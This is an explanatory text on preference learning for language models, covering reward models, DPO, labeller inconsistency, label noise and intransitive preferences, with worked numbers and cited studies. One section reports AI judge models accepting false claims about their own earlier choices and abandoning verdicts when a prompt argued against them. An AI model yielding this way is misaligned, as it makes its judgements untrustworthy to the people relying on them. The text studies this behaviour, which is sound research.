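At β = 0.1, the policy produces B about once in 4,800 answers, although labellers chose it in three comparisons out of ten. The formula gives this result whether those three choices were mistakes or came from people who wanted a different kind of answer. If they were mistakes, the result is good because the policy has filtered out noise, but if they were real preferences, the policy almost never gives those people the answer they wanted.

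The scale of the utility matters because doubling a reward gap squares the policy's odds, just as halving β does. If a margin in the loss raises the gap for a 70–30 pair from 0.85 to 1.43, then at β = 0.5 the policy answers A about 95% of the time instead of 84%. The reward models trained with and without the margin would have the same accuracy on that pair.

The policy also depends on how likely the reference model is to give each answer. If the reference model is nine times as likely to give B as A, then with the same 70% majority for A, the policy answers A only 21% of the time at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the reward outweighs the reference model's tendency to give B, and the policy answers A 99.8% of the time.

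### Direct preference optimisation

The formula for the ideal policy also works in reverse. Given a policy and a reference model, it shows which reward would make that policy ideal. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO, which needs no separate reward model, by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

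Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too many to calculate. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. Putting the remaining terms into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

−log σ(β log(π(preferred | x)/π_ref(preferred | x)) − β log(π(rejected | x)/π_ref(rejected | x))).

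Everything in this expression is easy to calculate. Two language models, the policy and the frozen reference, assign a probability to each of the two answers. The policy doesn't need to generate any text during training.

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the preferred answer 1.5 times as likely and the rejected answer half as likely. The ratio of their probabilities triples, and with β = 0.1 the predicted chance that a labeller picks the preferred answer rises from 50% to 53%. To predict 70%, the ratio would have to grow about 4,784-fold, the same factor by which the policy's odds grew in the earlier example.

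As with the reward model, DPO's gradient is larger for pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order, judged by its probabilities relative to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. In their tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. Later comparisons, including one by Swamy and colleagues, found an advantage in using a separate reward model.

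DPO makes the same assumptions about labellers as a separate reward model does. They come from the formula Rafailov and colleagues use for the probability of a choice, which is σ of the difference between two rewards. DPO changes how developers calculate those rewards, but it still gives each answer one utility for everyone and treats disagreement as random variation around it. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, DPO can represent any set of preferences that fits the Bradley–Terry model, but their proof doesn't cover preferences that don't fit it. Raheja and Pochhi likewise say that DPO removes the errors of a separate reward model but keeps the approximation that turns comparisons into individual rewards.

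DPO can be more exposed to the one-label problem. With a single label for a pair, the loss keeps falling as the ratio between the two answers grows, whatever the value of β. Raheja and Pochhi point out that the KL constraint holds only at DPO's final solution and doesn't restrain the policy during training. A related method, identity preference optimisation, replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one that is lowest at a fixed gap and rises again if training goes past it.

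### Do trained policies reproduce the rankings?

The formula describes a perfectly optimised policy. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested how close real models come to it by checking, for each labelled pair, whether the model gave a higher probability to the answer people had preferred. Most of the openly available chat models they tested did so for fewer than 60% of pairs on common datasets.

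One dataset recorded how labellers had split on each pair, so the researchers could also calculate how many pairs perfect training would get right. Four models with 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 Chat and Google's Gemma, got 40–42% of pairs right, judged by the probabilities of whole answers. Perfect training would have got more than 90% right at typical values of β.

Length explains part of this gap. Longer answers tend to be less probable, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, yet people often prefer longer answers. Adjusting for length raised the models' accuracy to 53–54%, still close to chance. The ideal figures may also be too high. If only a few people labelled each pair, they would sometimes all agree by luck, and the calculation would treat their agreement as near-certainty.

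Chen and colleagues used DPO to train three language models on Anthropic's comparisons. In the run they describe in most detail, which used a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings when the loss on new data reached its lowest point. Training had mostly widened the gap on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

The reason lies in the reference model. DPO's loss falls whenever the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, even if it remains much less probable. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected answer e²⁰ times as probable, which can easily happen with long texts because small differences at each token multiply. With β = 0.1, the loss on that pair must fall from 0.69 to 0.13 before the ranking flips. If the true preference split is 70–30, the ideal policy would shift the ratio by a factor of only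 about e⁸·⁵, too little to flip the ranking. Even the ideal policy would therefore rank some pairs wrongly, but the calculation of perfect training already allows for this and still leaves a large gap.

The loss also depends only on how the two answers' probabilities change relative to each other. It can therefore fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. The lost probability then goes to other answers that no labeller has compared. Chen and colleagues cite several studies that observed this.

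These models are now old, and methods that keep collecting comparisons of the policy's current answers may do better. Chen and colleagues stress that ranking accuracy isn't a measure of quality either, because the policy may never write either of the two answers in a labelled pair. They compared ranking accuracy with win rates judged by GPT-4. The two rose together early in training, but once the policy had moved far enough from the reference model, it ranked more of the labelled pairs correctly while its own answers won less often.

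## Labellers who contradict themselves

Reward models and DPO both allow for labellers who contradict themselves when two answers are close in quality. But labellers also contradict themselves for reasons that have little to do with how close the answers are.

### Slips, close calls and judgements made up on the spot

Of the first two moon-landing answers, A is correct and dull, and B is lively but wrong about weight. If a labeller thinks they are about equally good, almost anything can change her choice, and she may well choose differently next time. Inconsistency in close calls like this is the only kind that the Bradley–Terry model describes. When the utility gap is 5, the model gives her only about a 1 in 150 chance of picking the worse answer.

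A slip is a choice that doesn't match the labeller's own view. For example, she prefers A but clicks on B, or forgets which answer was on the left. Slips can happen on easy pairs as well as hard ones, so their rate doesn't fall to zero as the gap between the two answers grows.

She may also have had no view on how to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old until somebody asked. In that case she makes one up from whatever comes to mind. She may think about accuracy and pick A if the last answer she read was full of mistakes, but pick B if it was boring.

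Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF data often contains judgements of this kind, especially about harm, politics and other questions of value. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964 Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions had little relation to the answers they had given months earlier. Later experiments found that people choose differently when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die.

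Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a made-up judgement can still be informative. If a labeller picks A in 75% of contexts, it is reasonable to train on that as a weak preference for A. But if her choice depends on the wording of the question or the order of the answers, the 75% partly measures the labelling interface. And if she has no view at all and picks at random, her choices look the same as those of someone who finds the two answers about equally good, so the reward model learns that they are equally good.

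### Allowing for random answers

Christiano and colleagues dealt with slips in their 2017 experiments by assuming a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a constant rate, even when one option is far better. A random answer is right half the time, so the probability of picking A over B becomes

0.9 · σ(r(A) − r(B)) + 0.05.

However large the gap, the model now expects 5% of choices to go the wrong way. This greatly reduces the influence of a wrong label on a clear pair. Write g for the reward gap in favour of the better answer, and suppose a labeller picks the worse one. Under the standard loss, her label pulls the gap down with a strength of σ(g). With the correction, the strength is

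0.9 · σ(g) · σ(−g) / (0.05 + 0.9 · σ(−g)).

For a gap of 5, that is 0.00598 / 0.0560, or about 0.11.

| Reward gap | Pull of a wrong label, standard loss | Pull with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At a reward gap of 5, it takes about 148 correct labels to balance one wrong label under the standard loss, and about 17 with the correction.

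The correction also increases the gap that a given majority implies, from 0.85 to 0.96 for a 70% majority and from 2.20 to 2.83 for a 90% majority. A 95% majority no longer implies any finite gap, because slips alone could account for the other 5%. If the true rate of slips is lower than 10%, the correction counts some real disagreement as error. Christiano and colleagues assumed the 10% rate rather than estimating it, and their labellers spent three to five seconds on each pair of short video clips, so the rate may not suit people reading long answers.

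### Asking the same person twice

The direct way to measure inconsistency is to ask the same person the same question again, but few datasets include repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-repeats in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, people scored chat models' answers, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful a prompt was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of items with similar meanings that the same person had scored, and counted a conflict when the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found conflicts in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

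The PluriHarms figure overstates how inconsistent the raters were. In four of its seven pairs of prompts, one prompt is more harmful than the other, so a rater should score them differently. On the three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, 29.2% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30.

Even the equivalent prompts differed. One asked for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms. Another asked for a plan to maximise power output by adjusting boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater scored the first 100 and the second 0. The wording may have changed her judgement, or she may not have realised that the second request was dangerous.

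These are ratings, which can conflict without changing a comparison. A rater who becomes 20 points stricter over an afternoon will give conflicting scores but may still rank every pair the same way. The closest figure to a rate of reversed comparisons comes from the four pairs where one prompt was more harmful. Raters rated the less harmful prompt as more harmful, by more than 15 points, 7.9% of the time.

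Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of her own pairs, compared with 19.9% of pairs overall. For both figures to hold, the less consistent half of raters can have supplied at most about 35% of the pairs (19.9 / 56.4), so many of the individual rates are probably based on only a few judgements.

To find out why people contradicted themselves, the researchers examined the 44 PRISM conflicts in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They classified 25 (57%) as "non-attitudes", meaning that the rater had no real preference, and 14 as preferences made up on the spot. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The 57% is a share of cases already selected for being inconsistent, so it doesn't mean that 57% of all RLHF labels reflect no real preference. The researchers counted a conflict as a non-attitude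 if the text gave no plausible basis for a preference, which doesn't rule out a careless click.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, and that removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. But some of the gap in scores could arise because a rater who gives nearly everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing raters at random would also flip some close verdicts. The results show that harm labels can depend heavily on which raters developers keep, but they don't show that the consistent raters are right.

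*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a small test in which ten people compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, then compared the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. By the calculation used earlier for agreement between two labellers, this would mean that people made their usual choice about 80% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model predicts a similar rate if every pair has a reward gap of about 1.4.

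Close calls don't explain all the contradictions. When people first said an answer was "much better", they chose the same side again in only 34 of 46 cases, so they failed to repeat their choice 26% of the time. If 5% of choices on very clear pairs were slips, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, people would contradict themselves on only about 9.5% of those pairs. In some of the failures, people may have moved to "about the same", and some first judgements of "much better" were probably exaggerated. With only ten participants, the rate is very uncertain.

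People can be much more consistent when the question is narrower. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. Their ratings were highly stable over time, though different people agreed only modestly about overall similarity. Judging similarity differs from choosing the better answer, but the result suggests that inconsistency depends on the task as well as the person.

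### Swapping people's choices

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when someone else switches their choice. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset. After some choices, they saw a new page with only the answer they had supposedly picked and had to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants did not report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never reported one.

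Many participants defended the answer they had not chosen. One had chosen an explanation of why people associate Lucifer with Venus, the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The website recorded each choice before it made the swap, so the swaps did not make the original labels wrong. Someone who failed to notice a swap might still make the same choice if asked again. She could have a stable preference but a poor memory of which text she had picked, especially if the answers were similar. The participants matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many pairs were close.

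The 91% may also overstate how many people were fooled. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said that the answer wasn't the one they had chosen, so criticising the answer wasn't enough. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people described the trick even though they had never objected to it, and 40% of participants showed some form of awareness.

The experiment is better evidence against using explanations to check labels. A fluent reason for a choice doesn't show that the labeller had that reason when she chose, or even that she made the choice. The same caution applies to any interface that asks labellers to review and confirm their earlier choices. Swapped choices may also indirectly affect later labels. Wu cites earlier research in which swapped choices between faces carried over into people's later choices.

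### Whether AI judges are steadier

Developers who use AI models as labellers can repeat the same comparison cheaply. How often a model gives the same verdict depends partly on its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses each token. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that AI labellers run at a temperature of 1.0 agreed with themselves 86% of the time and with each other 76% of the time. Taking the majority verdict over repeated runs reduces the randomness, but it doesn't remove a tendency to prefer whichever answer comes first. Lowering the temperature makes a labeller more consistent, but it doesn't reduce how often the labeller is wrong.

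Small variations can still matter when the differences being measured are small. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran GPT-4o mini ten times on 200 examples per task. The average scores were precise enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but their uncertainty was about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

Wu also tried a version of the swap on fifteen AI models, most of them now well behind the leading systems. Each model chose between two answers, explained its choice, and was then told it had picked the other answer. Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time.

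The models had an advantage over the human participants, because each model's first reply was still in the text it was processing. When Wu had the models first reply with only a letter and no reasons, four of the fifteen accepted false statements significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false statement.

Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the prompt correctly stated the model's choice but argued that the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. This matters if people discuss verdicts with an AI judge before recording them, but an AI labeller that gives only one verdict isn't exposed to this pressure.

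### What random errors do to a reward model

Over many labels, random errors average out enough to show which answer is better, but they still distort the estimate of how much better it is. The common reply that random errors average out is therefore only partly right.

Suppose every label has the same probability ε of being reversed, whatever the pair. If careful labellers would pick A with probability p, the recorded labels favour A with probability

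p + ε(1 − 2p).

As long as ε is below 50%, reversing labels leaves the majority on the same side but shrinks the reward gap, and large gaps shrink proportionally more. With 10% of labels reversed, a 70% majority becomes 66% and its gap falls from 0.85 to 0.66, while a gap of 5 falls to 2.14. Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of the smaller gap, not the original one. The shrinkage affects a policy trained with a drift penalty, and changing the penalty's weight β can't restore the gaps because they have shrunk by different proportions.

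In his third experiment, Wu reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's 160,800 training comparisons, then trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward gap was much more sensitive, halving when 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger.

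If the reward model fits the labels perfectly, the formula predicts that the gaps will halve by the time 25% of the labels are reversed. Random reversals alone therefore can't explain why the larger model's gaps didn't halve until 33%. Wu's results don't show whether size or some other difference between the two models made the larger one more robust.

A model can also change many of its preferences with only a small drop in accuracy. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model changed its preferred answer on about 11% of test pairs. Its accuracy hardly changed because pairs it newly got right offset many of the new errors.

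The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in two other ways, choosing either the pairs with the largest reward gaps or those with the smallest. Reversing the pairs with the largest gaps left most of the signal intact, and the smaller model changed its preference on 23% of test pairs. Reversing those with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, and the model changed its preference on 40%.

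This is surprising, because reversing the label on a truly tied pair replaces one random label with another. The pairs with small gaps must have contained real information about people's preferences, even if a reward model could barely separate the responses. Wu worries that labellers are most easily swayed on such pairs. If so, real errors would do more damage than the same number of errors spread evenly.

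He then used the reward models to choose among 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. As the share of reversed labels rose, the chosen answers got worse, and at 50% they were no better than random picks. The model trained with 50% of labels reversed still gave its chosen answers higher scores as it had more to choose from. Wu judged quality with the reward model trained on the original labels, so the test measures how far the other models departed from that model rather than from what people wanted.

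Developers may not notice such errors for a long time. Wu cites UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset in which a scoring bug affected the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

### Errors that depend on the pair or the labeller's state

Averaging works much less well when errors push in the same direction. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) describe when errors caused by a labeller's state, such as stress, average out. If the effects are independent and centred on her normal preferences, they behave like ordinary noise. If a stressful job keeps shifting people's choices in one direction, collecting more labels does not remove the shift.

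For example, suppose a labeller picks A over B 80% of the time when rested, but 40% of the time when tired. If she is tired for half her judgements, she will pick A 60% of the time overall. The learned reward gap between A and B is then 0.41, instead of the 1.39 it would be if she were always rested, and hiring more people with the same workload won't correct it.

Shared working conditions can also make labellers' errors correlated, so each extra label adds less information. If 100 people judge a pair and the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.05, their average is only as precise as that of about 17 independent people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to look for such effects but haven't measured them. Most public evidence about strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, and little comes from people who compare chat answers.

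Attention may vary from pair to pair as well. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a choice as

d + a · g,

where g is the utility gap that a labeller would find after careful thought, a is how much of it her attention picks up, and d covers other influences, such as a habit of choosing the first answer. If a is the same for every pair and d is zero, limited attention only changes the unit of utility. If it varies, the reward model can't tell a small difference from a large one that people miss.

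Suppose a careful reader would put answer A 3 units above answer B because of B's false line about weight, but most labellers read quickly, so a is only 0.1. They pick A 57% of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.3. It scores the two answers as nearly equal, although A is much better.

Collecting more labels is an expensive remedy, because the number needed rises sharply as attention falls. Xing proves a lower limit on the number of labels needed to tell which of two answers is better with at most a 5% chance of error. For a gap of 1 between the answers, the limit is 4 labels with full attention (a = 1) and 325 when a is 0.1. If a is zero, no number of labels is enough.

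Uneven attention can also cause the kind of misranking seen earlier with X, Y and Z. In Xing's example, labellers pick the best of three answers over each of the others 60% of the time. They attend much more closely to the difference between the other two, and pick the second-best over the worst 88% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then ranks the second-best answer highest. A bigger reward model wouldn't fix this, because the same choices fit many combinations of utility and attention.

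Some evidence suggests that people's sensitivity varies this much, though it doesn't come from judging text. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. For the smallest difference, the fitted curves imply that the least sensitive person would be right about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%.

### Training methods that expect wrong labels

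If developers know how often labels are reversed, they can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that replaces the loss on each comparison with

((1 − ε) · loss as labelled − ε · loss with the label reversed) / (1 − 2ε).

Each label is correct with probability 1 − ε and reversed with probability ε. Averaging the corrected loss over these two cases cancels the terms for the reversed label and leaves the ordinary loss on the true label. At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information.

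The method of Christiano and colleagues corresponds to ε = 0.05. With many labels on each pair, it gives the same gap as the corrected loss, but the two treat individual labels very differently. At a gap of 5, a wrong label has a slightly larger gradient under the corrected loss than under the standard loss, at 1.05 instead of 0.99. The corrected loss compensates by giving each correct label a gradient of 0.06 instead of 0.007. This makes the corrected loss risky when a pair has only one label, because it then falls without limit as the gap grows.

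Choosing ε is also difficult. The *Guide* says that rates between 5% and 20% cover most real data. People in the three-day retest seemed to depart from their usual choice about 20% of the time, but many of those changes were probably close calls, which the Bradley–Terry model already accounts for. Setting ε to 20% would therefore correct for them twice.

Other methods allow the error rate to vary. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) separates what a labeller intends from what she records, and uses features of each pair to estimate the chance that the label was reversed. This is more realistic than assuming a single rate, but it works only if those features can distinguish a mistake from an unusual preference.

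Researchers usually test these methods by adding errors to the labels. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) uses datasets with 20% and 40% of the labels reversed. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) also reverses labels according to the length of the answers, and reports that its method was more accurate than earlier robust methods with both kinds of error. These tests let researchers compare the result with the original labels, but they don't show how much a method would help with the unmarked errors already in those labels.

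Some kinds of labelling error may need little correction. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested a reward model that learns from graded preferences. With systematically shifted labels, the model's RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% without the shifts. Random errors did more harm, though accuracy declined gradually.

### Repeated questions, response times and better instructions

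A labelling team can measure its own inconsistency by repeating a small share of its questions. If it collects 30,000 judgements and uses 5% of them to repeat earlier questions, it gets 1,500 repeats, enough to estimate a 68% consistency rate to within about 1.2 percentage points (one standard error). Repeating the clearest pairs would also give a better estimate of slips, since few of those pairs should be close calls.

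Ghafouri and colleagues suggest dropping or down-weighting judgements that show no sign of a real preference, but say this has not yet been shown to improve reward models. They also found that age, politics and other traits did little to predict who would be inconsistent, so developers can't easily screen out inconsistent labellers when hiring.

Response times might help separate close pairs from clear ones. In the experiment with bars, people took 2.2 seconds on average when both bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time gave some information about the size of the difference, which a single choice gave almost none of. With chat answers, labellers could take longer because the text is long, so developers would have to adjust for reading time.

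Another approach is to change how people choose so that their choices better fit the assumed model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple game in which a delivery vehicle moves around a grid to collect coins and reach a goal. People compared two short routes. One model of their choices assumes that they prefer the route that earns more points, and another that they prefer the route with fewer bad decisions, even if it has earned fewer points so far.

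Showing people the relevant score for each route brought their choices closer to whichever model the researchers wanted, but in real use developers don't know the true scores, which is why they need labellers. Teaching people a rule also brought their choices closer to the intended model, with ten people in each group. When people learned a rule in one game and then played another, their choices moved significantly towards the points rule but not towards the decisions rule, perhaps because the decisions rule took too much effort to apply.

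Changing the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices significantly towards the points model. Asking which path showed better decision-making didn't produce a significant change in the basic game. In a version that involved chance, a question meant to encourage a third rule significantly moved choices towards the decisions model instead.

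The learned rewards usually improved, but not always. People who learned the points rule followed it more closely, yet the rewards fitted to their choices led to comparatively poor play. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to recover the reward from that kind of choice. Their specific rules wouldn't transfer directly to most chat training, because it compares single answers, for which the models they studied make the same predictions.

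## Preferences that do not fit on one scale

One labeller in the moon-landing example made choices that no set of utilities fits, because a different quality decided each pair. Lambert points out in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and much else into a single number. A labeller who considers every quality each time can also make choices that no set of utilities fits.

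Suppose a labeller reads three answers, A, B and C, to a question about how vaccines work.

| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | worst | middle |
| B | middle | best | worst |
| C | worst | middle | best |

Suppose a labeller compares answers on accuracy, tone and brevity, and picks whichever is better on at least two of the three. She prefers A to B for its accuracy and tone, B to C for its accuracy and brevity, and C to A for its brevity and tone. Her choices form a cycle even though she follows the same sensible rule every time.

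A second labeller considers only one quality at a time, and he considers each of the three equally often. At any moment he has an ordinary ranking, such as A, B, C when he is thinking about accuracy. But over many comparisons he picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Because people's choices vary, researchers state transitivity in terms of probabilities. If a labeller picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, transitivity requires that they also pick A over C at least half the time.

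- **Weak stochastic transitivity** holds if she also picks A over C at least half the time.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity** holds if she picks A over C at least as often as she makes the more frequent of the other two choices.

The Bradley–Terry model is stricter than the strong version. In the earlier example with rates of 70% and 80%, the model allows only about 90% for A over C, while the strong version allows any rate from 80% up and the weak version any rate from 50% up. The 60% in that example therefore satisfies the weak version but not the strong one. The labeller who thinks about one quality at a time violates even the weak version, since he picks A over C only a third of the time.

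### Fitting utilities to a cycle

If he compares each pair equally often, every answer wins half of its comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair, although the true majorities are all 67%. It makes the same prediction for the first labeller, whose choices never vary.

Now suppose developers ask about A and B twice as often as about the other pairs. The utilities become about 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B. A comes top only because developers ask more often about the comparison it tends to win. If they asked twice as often about B and C instead, B would come top.

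Training can magnify these small gaps. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives the three answers equally often, the ideal policy gives A 75% of the time, C 20% and B 5%, even though the labeller prefers C to A two times in three.

### Tversky's gambles

The classic evidence that people's preferences can form cycles comes from Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used a series of five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 (gamble a) to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00 (gamble e). Each step raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents. Students saw the chance only as the shaded part of a disc, so a difference of 1/24 was hard to notice. Tversky expected some of them to choose by the prize when two gambles were close together in the series and by the chance of winning when they were far apart.

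He screened 18 Harvard students, kept the eight who seemed likely to behave this way, and had each compare every pair 20 times over five weeks. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, and by his tests the violation was statistically significant for five. One student picked a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60% of the time, but picked a over e only 15% of the time.

Tversky gave 36 other students a short version of the test. Thirteen met his criterion for cyclical choices, but only 6 did when the chances of winning were spaced further apart. The rate of cyclical choices therefore depends on the options as well as on the people choosing.

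In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* that most such evidence doesn't show intransitive preferences. Their example is an adviser who always chooses the meeting place closest to where she has just taught. Her ranking is transitive on any one day, but because she teaches in a different building on each of three days, her choices over a term form a two-in-three cycle like the second labeller's.

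This explanation can still fail a test. Whenever someone's current ranking puts A above B and B above C, it must also put A above C. So over many choices,

P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1.

If P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both two-thirds, any mixture of transitive rankings must have P(A over C) of at least one-third. A cycle of two-thirds majorities just meets this minimum, because its P(A over C) is exactly one-third. With three-quarters majorities, the minimum rises to one-half but P(A over C) is only one-quarter, so no mixture of transitive rankings can produce that cycle.

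Tversky's student should have picked a over e at least 30% of the time, but did so only 15% of the time. With only 20 choices per pair, though, chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.34). Regenwetter and colleagues found a significant violation for only one of the eight students. They then ran their own version with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 resulting sets of choices violated the condition significantly, and both came from the same student.

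Their test caught 77% of violations in simulations, but those violations were spread across the whole range of possible choices, and many would have been large. The test evidently misses some moderate violations, since it didn't flag a student who fell 15 points short. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts this approach with another and notes that it assumes people draw a new preference from a mixture for every choice. Someone who keeps the same ranking for ten questions in a row would break that assumption.

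Regenwetter and colleagues' argument defends people's rationality more than it defends reward models. A labeller whose ranking changes from moment to moment can have transitive preferences at every moment, but if his choices add up to a cycle, no single utility function fits them. For RLHF, the relevant question is how often people violate weak or strong stochastic transitivity, whatever the reason. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications of Tversky's task and report that many people violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. That is compatible with what Regenwetter and colleagues found.

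### Cycles in comparisons of chat answers

Gambles differ in two respects and chat answers in many more, so cycles could be more common among the latter. Measuring how often they occur requires one person to compare all three pairs among three answers, preferably several times. Ordinary RLHF data rarely allows this, because most answers appear in only one pair, and a ranking of several answers can't contain a cycle. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) noted that there was no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences.

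*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) analysed human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. GPT-4 beat every other model in the selection more than half the time, but the votes violated stronger forms of transitivity. Since the votes came from many people and different prompts, they don't show whether any individual was intransitive. Pooled votes can form cycles even when each person's ranking is perfectly consistent.

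Rates for AI judges are easier to find. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of comparisons between long answers, reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports 10.8% for a small Llama 3 model.

These percentages should be compared with the rate of cycles expected by chance. A judge that flips a coin for each pair will produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. Even a judge that follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and picks the stronger response in the three pairs 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, will produce a cycle 11% of the time. So if a judge's verdicts vary between runs, a rate of 10% or 15% doesn't show that its preferences are intransitive.

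The direction of the cycles is more informative because, under the Bradley–Terry model, a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is as likely as its reverse. If one direction is much more common over repeated comparisons of the same three answers, random variation around a fixed utility can't explain the difference.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open AI models to compare 50 items in each of four sets: jokes, people in a runaway-car dilemma, US cities by population and isotopes by half-life. The models judged every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings. Chawla and colleagues then measured how far the results fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, and compared this with the shortfall that chance would produce if each model had a single noisy ranking.

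The shortfall was too large in nearly every case, and it remained significant with the wording and order held fixed. In the car dilemma, for example, one model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

They suggest that each model contains several rankings and uses one or another at random, like the second labeller. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single one. But in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture used only one ranking, so the violations there were either too small to support a second ranking or had another cause. Models also violated strong transitivity on city populations, which do lie on a single scale. A violation can therefore come from patchy knowledge rather than from several sets of values.

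### Testing whether one utility fits the sizes of preferences

Choices can be free of cycles and still not fit a cardinal utility. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* by asking six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to state preferences in dollars. They gave each model a short description of what a person wants from a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. Some questions asked for the most the person would pay for a given option. Others asked how much the price of one option would have to change for the person to find two offers equally good.

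A single utility links the two kinds of answer. If a model's answers imply that the person would pay $500 for one flight and $420 for another, and the two cost the same, then raising the better flight's price by $80 should make the person indifferent between them. Ford and colleagues asked each of 300 questions 15 times and looked for the dollar values that best fit the average answers. They assumed that a dollar is worth the same at any price, but put no restrictions on the value of each option.

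No set of values fitted any of the six models. The typical remaining error was 1.6–6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9–44.9% for hotels. In 42–88% of cases, depending on the model, a direct comparison of two offers differed significantly from the values the same model gave them separately.

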